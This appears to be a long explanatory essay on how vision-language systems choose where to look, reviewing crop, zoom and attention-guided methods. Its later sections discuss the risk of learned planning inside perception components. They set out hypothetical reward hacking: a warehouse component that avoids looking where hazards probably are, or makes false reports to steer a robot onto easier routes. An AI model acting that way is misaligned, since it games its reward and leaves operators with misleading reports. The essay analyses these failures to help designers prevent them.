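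On 50 new scenes, people judged that EyeVLA had made the target clear and central in 96% of trials. Its underlying model, Qwen2.5-VL, succeeded in 12% when asked directly for the camera settings, and in 70% when asked only for a box around the target, which a fixed formula then converted into settings. Most of the skill therefore came from Qwen2.5-VL's existing ability to locate things in pictures, and much of what EyeVLA added was accurate aiming.

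Cropping leaves the original picture in the model's context, but a camera that zooms in on a pen stops recording the rest of the room. If someone puts a cup on the table while the camera is zoomed in, zooming out will show the cup but not who put it there. Zooming in on the wrong thing can therefore permanently lose information, unlike a bad crop of a stored image.

### Learning where to crop from the answer

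DeepEyes and Mini-o3, two systems trained with GRPO, can take several crops while working on a question. *CropVLM* (Carvalho, Dias and Martins, 2025) trains a simpler system in which the effect of choosing a region is easier to see. A small model with 256 million parameters takes the picture and the question and outputs a single box. A separate model then answers the question from the whole picture and the crop. Since there is only one crop, enlarging one region leaves every other region unenlarged.

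The small model first learned to imitate boxes from a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It then tried six boxes for each question. The main reward for a box was the log-probability that an answering model gave to the correct answer after seeing the crop, so nobody had to mark the right region. A valid box also earned a bonus.

Suppose the question asks for an invoice number. Two of the six boxes contain it, and with those crops the answering model gives the correct number a probability of 0.6. With the other four, the probability is 0.1. The log-probabilities are −0.51 and −2.30, and across the six boxes they have an average of −1.71 and a standard deviation of 0.84. GRPO therefore gives the two good boxes an advantage of about 1.41 and the others about −0.71. This compares places that the model tried, which the attention loss in Reinforced Attention Learning does not do.

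The table gives average scores on four tests of reading text, documents and diagrams. Both models worked at the resolution shown.

| Resolution | No crop | Crops learned by imitation | Crops learned by imitation, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | 28.45 | 32.26 | 38.13 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 44.55 | 46.55 | 50.89 |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 50.16 | 49.29 | 52.64 |

The answering model never changed, so it can't have improved by learning to read better. The last two columns both use one crop per question, so the difference between them comes from the crops' position and size. At the lowest resolution, better crops added almost 6 points. As the resolution rose, the total gain over no crop fell from 9.7 points to 2.5, which is what one would expect if crops mainly make up for a poor first view. Carvalho and colleagues trained and tested on different parts of the same question collections, so the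 gains may be smaller on unfamiliar material.

### Removing or replacing the crops

Most crop-and-zoom systems use one model to request crops and to answer, and training changes both abilities at once. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated them by testing each model every 80 training steps, once with the crop tool and once without it. The effect of the tool at any point is

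$$\text{accuracy with tool}-\text{accuracy without tool}=\text{failures it fixes}-\text{successes it breaks}$$

where each term on the right is a share of all questions. Take 100 made-up questions. Before training, a model gets 62 right without the tool. With it, the model fixes 4 failures but breaks 6 successes, and ends up with 60. After training it gets 74 right without the tool, fixes 3, breaks 2 and reaches 75. The score with the tool has gone up by 15, but 12 of those points appear without the tool too. The other 3 come from breaking fewer correct answers, and the tool actually fixes one failure fewer than before.

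Ma and colleagues found this general pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on six benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from the models getting better at answering without the tool. Training also made the tool less harmful, but the models made only limited progress at using crops to correct mistakes. So a higher score after crop-and-zoom training is weak evidence that a model has learned to look in better places. Both models are small, and larger ones may make better use of the tool.

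A model can still depend on its crops when it answers, even if training improved mostly other things. *VisualNeedle* (2026) tested this by returning black images when models requested crops, and accuracy fell. Black images might confuse a model as well as deprive it of detail, but blurred and pixelated crops also removed much of the benefit. When the tool returned random regions, GPT-5.4 scored 23.67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.67%, better than with no tool but worse than with the crops they had requested. The location of the crop therefore mattered. Random crops may have helped because they sometimes included the target.

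A model can depend on its crops without checking them. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) replaced a model's first crop and recorded what it did next. CodeV, one of the models, often zoomed again when the replacement was useless, but it also zoomed again when the crop contained the target, with an error rate of 84.5%. Its second attempts therefore don't show that it had detected a problem with the first crop.

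More precise crops don't necessarily lead to better answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that DeepEyes drew tighter boxes than Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models but did not reason more accurately. A looser box is more likely to include the target and also shows what surrounds it.

The number of visual tokens can't explain the gains that Shi and colleagues report for Q-Zoom, even though a crop gives the model more of them. Q-Zoom first predicts whether a question needs a closer view and crops only if it does. With at most 1,024 visual tokens, it beat the best score that Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached with up to 4,096 tokens for the whole picture, by 8.1% on high-resolution tests and 1.1% on documents and text. Some of the improvement may come from Q-Zoom's extra training on difficult cases rather than from cropping.

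### Software that obeys attention weights

A model's calculations can determine where the system looks even if the model doesn't write a box. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) introduced a method, also known as ViCrop, that derives the box from the attention weights. According to Li and Peng (2026) in *BVS*, the software takes the last token's attention weights from one layer and crops the region where they are highest relative to a reference. In a common version, the reference is the model's attention when given a generic prompt, such as a request to describe the image. This discounts patches that receive high attention whatever the question is.

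Suppose one region has a total attention weight of 0.32 and another has 0.30. In an ordinary model, both contribute almost equally to an average. With the cropping software attached, the first region gets hundreds of new tokens and the second gets none. If the weights shift to 0.30 and 0.32, the average hardly changes, but the software crops the second region instead. The attention head performs the same calculation with or without the software, but its weights select an observation only when the software uses them to aim the crop.

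Those weights were not trained to choose where to look, and using them for that gives mixed results. *LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the method left accuracy on V* unchanged at 75.9%. It raised the score on HR-Bench 8K, a test with very large pictures, from 58.9% to 64.9%, but lowered it slightly on the 4K version. The results depend partly on which token's attention the software reads. *ActiveScope* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) located targets with an F1 score of 40.9 using the attention of the first answer token, and 65.0 using that of the words naming the objects in the question. F1 combines how many targets a method finds with how many of its boxes are right. When a question mentions a red backpack and a clock, the first answer token's attention tends to focus on only one of them.

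LookWise adds a choice of whether to crop. The model first answers from the whole picture, and the software averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens to measure confidence. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, for example, give a confidence of 0.7. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the software keeps the first answer. Otherwise, the model names the objects the question is about, and the software prompts it for each one's location and reads the attention weights for the object's name. The software slides windows of eight sizes over the resulting map and selects the one that stands out most from its surroundings. The model then answers again using the whole picture and the crop.

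This raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 75.9% to 86.4% on V* and from 58.9% to 70.0% on HR-Bench 8K. On AOKVQA, a test that depends more on general knowledge than on visual detail, LookWise cropped only 32.4% of the pictures. It scored 73.1% in under 13 minutes, compared with 72.0% in 26 minutes when it cropped every picture. Unnecessary crops can also cause mistakes. When asked what the signs on a street prohibit, the model correctly answered "speeding" from the whole picture, but it answered "slow down" after a crop of a sign that read "SLOW DOWN".

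Confidence is only a rough substitute for the value of information. A model's confidence can be low because it can't read a label or because it has no information about the brand on it, and a closer view helps only in the first case. Answering once before deciding whether to crop also takes time. On V*, where 77% of the pictures needed a crop, the selective version took 14 minutes longer than cropping everything, presumably because it often had to answer twice. Shen and colleagues also describe how to set the threshold from examples. The chosen threshold maximises the share of useful crops taken minus a constant times the share of useless crops taken. Raising the constant makes the system crop less often, much as a larger penalty per crop would.

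### A search that can correct the first impression

If attention settles on the wrong object, a system that crops only there has no way to recover. Li and Peng instead treat the attention map as a first guess and search from it, without training the model. Their method, BVS, assumes that every possible crop has an unknown relevance between 0 and 1. For each crop it keeps an estimate μ of the relevance and a measure σ of how uncertain that estimate is, and it looks next where

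$$\mu+\kappa\sigma$$

is largest, with κ setting how much uncertainty counts in a crop's favour. This is Bayesian optimisation, a standard way of searching when each trial is expensive. Suppose attention suggests a shop window with μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.05, while a dark doorway has μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2. With κ = 2, the window scores 0.7 and the doorway 0.8, so BVS examines the doorway.

The vision-language model then rates the relevance of the crop, and BVS updates its estimates for that place and similar views. BVS treats neighbouring wide views as more alike than neighbouring close-ups, because a slight sideways shift changes a wide view little but can make a close-up miss its target. At the end, BVS combines the most relevant regions into one picture for the final answer.

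| Method, with Qwen3-VL-8B | V* | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 82.7 | 72.8 |
| ViCrop (one crop where attention is highest) | 84.8 | 74.0 |
| ZoomEye (searches a tree of smaller and smaller regions) | 90.1 | 75.5 |
| BVS | 93.2 | 79.5 |

Both methods that examined several regions did better than the one that relied on attention alone. In BVS, a formula outside the neural network picks the next place to look, while the network supplies the first guess and the ratings.

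### GazeVLM's LOOK blocks

GazeVLM works without crops. While it reasons, the model can write a LOOK tag with a target's name and the coordinates of a box, describe what is there, and then close the block. Ebouky and colleagues call this a gaze action. The encoder processes the picture once at the start, and the model receives no new visual tokens afterwards.

During training, the LOOK tag has a direct effect on attention. While the model writes its description, the software lowers the attention score $s_i$ of every visual token outside the box:

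$$\tilde{s}_i=s_i-4\times\frac{D_i^2}{2\times 0.25^2}=s_i-32D_i^2$$

$D_i$ is the distance from the token's patch to the box, with the picture's width and height both set to 1. The change multiplies the exponential of a patch's score by 0.73 at a distance of 0.1 and by 0.0003 at 0.5, where the patch is practically invisible. It applies to every head in every layer when text attends to the picture. If the model has already looked at other boxes, the patches inside them keep their full scores. All scores return to normal when the block closes.

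For those few words, looking at one part of the image means attending less to the rest. Soft attention doesn't normally require this tradeoff, because one head can attend to patches that another neglects, but here the software suppresses the same patches in all heads. The suppression ends with the block, and the tokens themselves never change. At deployment, Ebouky and colleagues remove the suppression altogether, so the tag no longer forces any restriction on attention.

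The model learned first from 11,080 worked examples and then through GRPO. A correct answer earned 1.5 with at least one valid look and 0.7 without one. A wrong answer lost 0.2 with a look and 0.5 without one. Ignoring smaller bonuses and penalties, a model that always answered correctly without looking would average 0.7. If looking reduced its chance of being right to 55%, it would still average 0.55 × 1.5 − 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.735 by looking. The reward therefore hardly teaches a model when looking is worthwhile. A box is valid if it has a reasonable size and a description, so the reward does not check whether the target is inside. Ebouky and colleagues acknowledge that their model is biased towards looking, which they attribute to the worked examples.

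They also trained a matched baseline with the same pictures, examples and rewards but without the suppression. That model writes LOOK blocks too.

| Model | HRBench-4k | HRBench-8k | MathVista | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before this training | 79.5 | 73.6 | 71.7 | 83.2 |
| Matched baseline, no suppression | 79.0 | 74.4 | 68.1 | 85.5 |
| GazeVLM | 83.4 | 78.0 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| DeepEyes (crops and zooms) | 75.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | – |

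Writing boxes helped the baseline little on large pictures, while suppression during training raised the score on HRBench-8k by 3.6 points, or about 29 of its 800 questions. This gain appeared only during GRPO. After the worked examples alone, the model trained with suppression was 2.5 points behind on that test. Suppression made almost no difference on charts.

The comparison with DeepEyes is weak evidence about whether looking internally is better than cropping, because DeepEyes has a different base model and Qwen3-VL-4B already beat it on three of these tests before any training with LOOK tags. GazeVLM does use fewer output tokens per question on HRBench-4k, 266 compared with 1,325 for DeepEyes.

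GazeVLM's attention follows its own boxes even without the suppression. Ebouky and colleagues measured the overlap between the patches in a box and the patches that received the most attention, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.13 when the untrained model read GazeVLM's text, 0.36 in GazeVLM without the suppression and 0.44 with it switched back on. The suppression didn't improve accuracy, and it lowered the MathVista score from 73.3 to 69.4.

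Preventing the model from writing LOOK blocks lowered its accuracy from 82% to 76% on 100 questions from HRBench-4k and from 76% to 71% on 100 from HRBench-8k. The blocks evidently help, but removing them removes both the written descriptions and the shift in attention. The descriptions might account for part of the benefit, because the model can read them when it answers.

A LOOK tag therefore changes what the model writes next and how it weights the visual tokens it already has. It doesn't determine which observation the model receives, so it isn't a look action in the sense used here. Ebouky and colleagues point out that the encoder can lose a target that covers only a handful of pixels, and that reweighting won't bring it back. They suggest encoding the region again in such cases, which would make the LOOK tag a look action without changing its wording.

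### The policy and the heads

A vision-language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so it gives a probability to every box it could write. If it gives the four coordinates of a box probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9 in turn, it will write that box about 45% of the time. These probabilities form a policy that depends on the picture, the question and the text so far. CropVLM's training treats them as a policy and raises the probability of boxes that led to better answers.

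The network that computes this policy consists largely of soft attention, which is compatible with choosing a single box. Its heads average information, and later layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token. The software then selects a token by drawing from those probabilities or taking the most likely one. The choice of box happens at this last step but depends on the earlier averaging, roughly as a driver's brain can combine many signals before she turns her head once.

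Whether the box is a look action depends on what is connected to the network. After disconnecting the crop tool, the model can still write the same coordinates, with the same attention weights in every head up to that point, but it won't receive a crop. Adding LookWise to a model that never writes a box makes its attention weights determine which part of the picture it sees in detail. Both changes are to the program around the heads, which do the same calculations as before. The look action belongs to the whole system, including the network, the program that carries out the request, and the file or camera that supplies the new view.

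## Could choosing where to look lead a perception component to plan?

Designers often build AI systems from parts with separate jobs, and one part has to choose where to look. In a warehouse robot, for instance, a *perception component* might aim the camera and report what is there, while a separate planner uses the reports to pick a route. A part that only reports seems to have no use for plans, and some safety proposals rely on keeping such jobs apart. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, suggest that many narrow AI services might be less likely to develop planning of their own than one general system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, mention proposals for passive oracles, which avoid agents altogether.

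If the component chooses its own observations, this is less obvious. The argument goes as follows:

1. A designer separates perception from planning, so that only the planner works out sequences of actions.
2. The perception component can't observe everything, and each observation has a cost, so it has to choose.
3. The best observation to make now can depend on the observations that will follow.
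4. Training rewards good reports, so it favours any internal process that chooses observations well, and planning is one such process.
5. The designer may therefore get a second planner, inside the component that should only report.

The argument applies only to perception components that have a look action, such as a network that outputs camera angles as well as a list of objects. Whether a good choice of where to look depends on later choices varies with the task. It does in the exclusive-or problem with two lamps, but Schütz and colleagues found that many real datasets have little structure that rewards planning.

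Even where planning would help, training may produce a fixed routine instead, as it could on the lamp problem. So the argument depends mostly on when training would favour a planner over a good routine.

### When training produces a search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A component that compares sequences of looks and scores each by the expected accuracy of the resulting report would fit this definition. A bottle cap doesn't fit, although it keeps water in a bottle well, because its designer did the searching. Image classifiers generally aren't optimisers, since training does the searching and the finished network only classifies. *Selection vs Control* points out that the definition also leaves out control processes. A camera mount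 that keeps a ball in view by correcting each error as it arises can look purposeful without comparing any plans.

If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimiser*. They expect this to happen more often when tasks are varied, and they give a simple model of why. Training can supply *P* bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. It has to spread them over *N* situations that each need a different policy. Alternatively, it can spend *f(x)* of those bits on building a network that does *x* bits of searching whenever it runs. Each situation then gets

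$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

As an example, *P* is 1,000 and building the ability to search uses up *f(x)* = 10*x*² of it, an invented function. With 10 situations, the best *x* is 0.5, and the total rises from the 100 bits that training alone would supply to 100.25. With 100 situations, the best *x* is 5, and the total rises from 10 to 12.5. With 200, the best choice is to use all of *P* to build the ability to search, which doubles the total from 5 to 10. A component that inspects similar parcels on a conveyor belt is near the low end of this range, and one that explores unfamiliar buildings is nearer the high end. But the model assumes that the situations have nothing in common, and looking routines often carry over. For example, following the outline of an object works in most buildings.

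Searching can also be a compact solution, and training tends to favour simple ones. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a general method for solving mazes takes far fewer instructions than the turn-by-turn route through one long maze. Similarly, a program that calculates the best place to look could be much shorter than a table listing the best place for every possible situation.

A penalty on computing time should discourage planning, because it favours responses that training has already worked out. This makes planning less likely in components that have to process many frames a second. A penalty on looks, however, can encourage planning. If moving the camera takes half a second and simulating a look takes a millisecond, simulating a hundred looks to avoid one useless movement saves time. Memory also makes planning easier, because the network can store intermediate results, and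 glimpse models already need memory to combine their glimpses.

But training also has to be able to produce a planner. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, most of which must improve it, and a partial search procedure may be no better than none. Hubinger and colleagues proposed their conditions on theoretical grounds, without experiments, and called the subject very poorly understood.

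Programmers can also write the planning themselves. In *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, Steven Byrnes (2020) contrasts planners that training discovers with a design in which people write the algorithm that learns, models the world and plans, while rewards steer its goals. If designers write the search that chooses where to look, they can inspect it and limit its options. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coded optimisation might also reduce the need for a network to develop its own. BVS already works this way, using a formula outside the network to pick the next crop.

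### What competence at several steps requires

Richens and colleagues prove a result that doesn't depend on how an agent was trained. Their agent receives a goal and acts to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine the probability *p* of any transition in its environment, with an error of at most

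$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a sticky door opens on 20% of pushes and δ is 0.1. The agent's choices reveal that probability to within 0.19 if it can handle 11 subgoals, and to within 0.06 if it can handle 101. Richens and colleagues conclude that such an agent must have learned a *world model*, an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. For example, one could ask the agent to make either of two things happen, "the door opens on at most *k* of 20 pushes" or "it opens on more than *k*", and require a different first action for each. A perfect agent picks the more likely outcome. At *k* = 3 it picks "more than 3", which has a 59% chance, and at *k* = 4 it picks "at most 4", which has a 63% chance. The switch at 4 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.2 for the probability that a push opens the door.

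But Richens and colleagues also prove that even a perfect agent needn't have learned a world model if its goals concern only the next step. If only one lever can open a door, an agent that wants the door open at the next step will pull that lever whether it works 2% of the time or 98%, so its choice can't be used to infer that probability.

An agent can have a model even when the theorem doesn't require one. For example, Rangrej and Clark's glimpse model looks only one step ahead, but it does so by generating guesses about the unseen parts of the picture.

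The theorem for longer goals doesn't establish that a perception component would plan, either. Richens and colleagues say it proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, but doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem also requires an agent that can pursue many different goals on request, whereas a perception component may have only one task. And it assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, so the agent would have no reason to choose where to look.

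*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and may choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. But the goals in the proof hardly require observations. After making its bet with the first action, the agent can move at random and still succeed as often as any agent could, because it has unlimited time. The goals concern the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without seeing any sign that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals were about observations instead, an agent could be perfect without knowing the underlying world, and that a penalty for taking time might make the theorem false. A penalty for each look is similar, so the extension doesn't settle what a component needs to learn to choose its looks well.

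### Plans inside a box-pushing agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence that training on a sequential task can produce planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network that runs three rounds of computation before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, and it learned from 250 million moves.

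Bush and colleagues first tested whether the agent's future moves could be predicted from the network's internal activity. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that each predict one fact from that activity. For each square, one set of probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. The simplest probes, which each received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square, did far better than probes that received the board itself.

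Across the whole board, these predictions formed connected routes. In Bush and colleagues' examples, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and some changed when the initial route was blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes became better predictions of what it later did.

They then changed the routes to see whether the agent's behaviour would change too. They built levels with a short way and a long way to the solution, where the agent normally takes the short one. Using the patterns the probes had learned, they altered the network's activity to mark the short way as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long way, and how often it did so after similarly strong changes based on random probes.

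| Layer changed | Agent's route, learned probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, learned probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random probes had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the learned probes did better in every comparison. This is good evidence that the network forms routes and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which a better route replaces a poor one. The experiments also didn't identify an explicit objective, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser requires.

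The Sokoban experiment has several of the features that should favour planning, including a huge variety of levels and an agent with memory and spare computing time. It shows that training can produce planning nobody programmed. But the agent sees the entire board and is rewarded for solving puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show that penalising each look would also produce planning.

### Rhymes that a language model plans

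A system can also plan without any look actions. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", the model internally represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before writing the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

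The model wasn't choosing what to observe. Its own words become part of its input, but they add no new information about the outside world. So soft attention doesn't rule out planning, and a designer can't keep a component from planning just by removing its control of the camera.

No study seems to have found planning in a component trained only to perceive. Claude learned to write, the Sokoban agent learned to solve puzzles, and Wilterson and Graziano's agent, which controlled a movable window, also earned points for catching a ball. Research on glimpse models has mostly measured where the models look and how accurately they answer, which can't distinguish a planner from a good fixed routine. Changing a network's internal activity might distinguish them. In the lamp problem, the first look is worth taking only because a second will follow. If researchers could erase a network's representation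 of the second look, a planner should no longer take the first, while a fixed routine would still take it.

### Why reward invites wishful seeing

Training can also go wrong more simply, without any planning. Byrnes once argued that reward should not directly train the brain's sensory processing, because it invites wishful thinking. If the brain got a reward for looking at beautiful ocean scenes, it would learn to interpret whatever it saw as an ocean scene. Learning to predict the next input avoids this, since that input shows whether the prediction was right. It also provides more information, because a reward is a single number, while a prediction error shows what was wrong and where.

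Some experiments had found reward-related activity in the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing. Byrnes thought changes in attention or learning speed could explain it. A reader replied that skill changes what people see. Experienced nurses, for example, can sometimes tell that a very premature baby has an infection while the tests are still negative, because they have learned to notice patterns of subtle signs.

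Byrnes then suggested that reward might be involved indirectly, by training the frontal lobe to direct the eyes and attention towards valuable information. The sensory areas would still learn by prediction, but they would learn faster about whatever had the person's attention. The nurses' visual systems would then get especially good at recognising signs of infection without any reward for seeing them. Byrnes has since told readers not to assume he still endorses everything in the post where he made the argument.

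An AI designer could divide the work in the same way, using rewards to train where the system points the camera and labels or predictions to train what it recognises. AdaptiveNN's training is split similarly, and its reward depends only on how much the answer's error falls. A worse reward could distort which images the system chooses to take, though the split would still protect how it interprets each one.

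### How the bias moves into looking

Suppose an aisle in the warehouse contains a hazard with probability 0.2, and the component can look once, with perfect accuracy and no penalty, before it reports. The table compares two rewards, each worth 1 point.

| What earns the point | Report "all clear" without looking | Look, then report what is there |
|---|---|---|
| A correct report | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| An "all clear" that no recorded image contradicts | 1.0 | 0.8 |

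With the first reward, looking adds 0.2 because it catches the hazards that a blind "all clear" would miss. With the second, a component that never looks always gets the point because no image can contradict its report. Looking would lower its reward by 0.2, since one look in five reveals a hazard. A warehouse could create the second reward by accident if it checked reports only against the component's own footage.

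In an ordinary decision problem, free information never has negative value, because the decision-maker can ignore it. Here it does, because the reward depends on what evidence exists as well as on the report and the state of the aisle. Even if the classifier is perfect and learns nothing from the reward, the choice of where to point the camera will still be biased.

Requiring the component to look doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there is a second aisle that has a hazard with probability 0.02, independently of the first, and the component takes exactly one look before making a single report on both aisles. If it earns a point for an accurate report, looking at the riskier aisle averages 0.984 points and looking at the safer one averages 0.804. If it earns a point for reporting "all clear" when its look doesn't contradict that, the averages are 0.8 for the riskier aisle and 0.98 for the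 safer one, so it learns to look at the safer aisle, where it is less likely to find a hazard.

A policy gradient could teach this as a simple habit. A planner could go further. For example, it could use a blurry overview to work out where a hazard probably is, then avoid close-ups of that spot.

Rewarding the camera for predictable images would cause a different bias, because it could earn the reward by pointing at a blank wall. *Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, treats perception and action as two ways to reduce prediction errors, either by changing the prediction or by changing the world to match it. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan questions how the theory separates the two. Someone who predicts a cup in their visual field because they intend to pick one up shouldn't be able to satisfy the prediction by looking at a picture of a cup. Kulveit, a researcher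 sympathetic to the theory, says that without some built-in preferences, a system that works this way would basically try to make its environment more predictable.

A bad reward can also distort soft attention weights. It might train a model to give the patches that show a hazard a weight of 0.01 when 0.3 would have led to a correct report. But if the frame is still in storage, a person, another model, or the same model with better attention weights can find the hazard in it. If the camera never pointed at the aisle and someone has since removed the hazard, no later analysis can find it. A log of the camera's movements would at least show that the camera never pointed there.

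### From planning looks to pursuing goals in the world

A perception component could plan where to look with no goal beyond making its next report accurate. For example, it might choose among camera angles. This is much narrower than planning how to get a robot across a warehouse, let alone how to influence the people who work there.

A narrow planner can still have the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and the two goals would lead to different behavior only in a new maze with blue doors. Similarly, a component trained only on orange hazards might plan an efficient search for orange objects and miss a grey hazard.

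Planning where to look starts to overlap with planning changes to the world when looking changes something. Turning a camera changes little, but a robot may have to move a box to see behind it. If the component can request such movements, its plans for looking are also plans for rearranging the warehouse. The two can also be connected by an end-to-end reward. If this rewards the component whenever the robot makes a quick delivery, the component can gain from a false report that sends the robot along a faster route.

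Even a reward for accuracy can have this effect if training adds it up over a long period. Suppose the robot is about to enter a dark aisle, where the component's next 20 reports will be right 90% of the time. The component first has to report whether the aisle is open, which it is. A correct report earns 1 point, and the next 20 earn 18 on average, for a total of 19. If the component falsely reports that the aisle is blocked, it earns nothing for that report, but the robot takes a well-lit route where 99% of reports are right. The next 20 then earn 19.8 on average, so the false report gains 0.8 points. The component is now using its report to control where the robot goes, and the report is also a look action because it determines what the component observes next.

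Training no longer rewards the false report if each report is credited only for its own accuracy. The looks that lead up to a report can still share its credit, as they must in the lamp problem for the first look to seem worthwhile. The designer should therefore extend credit far enough into the future to cover all the looks that contribute to a report, but not the observations that the report brings about.
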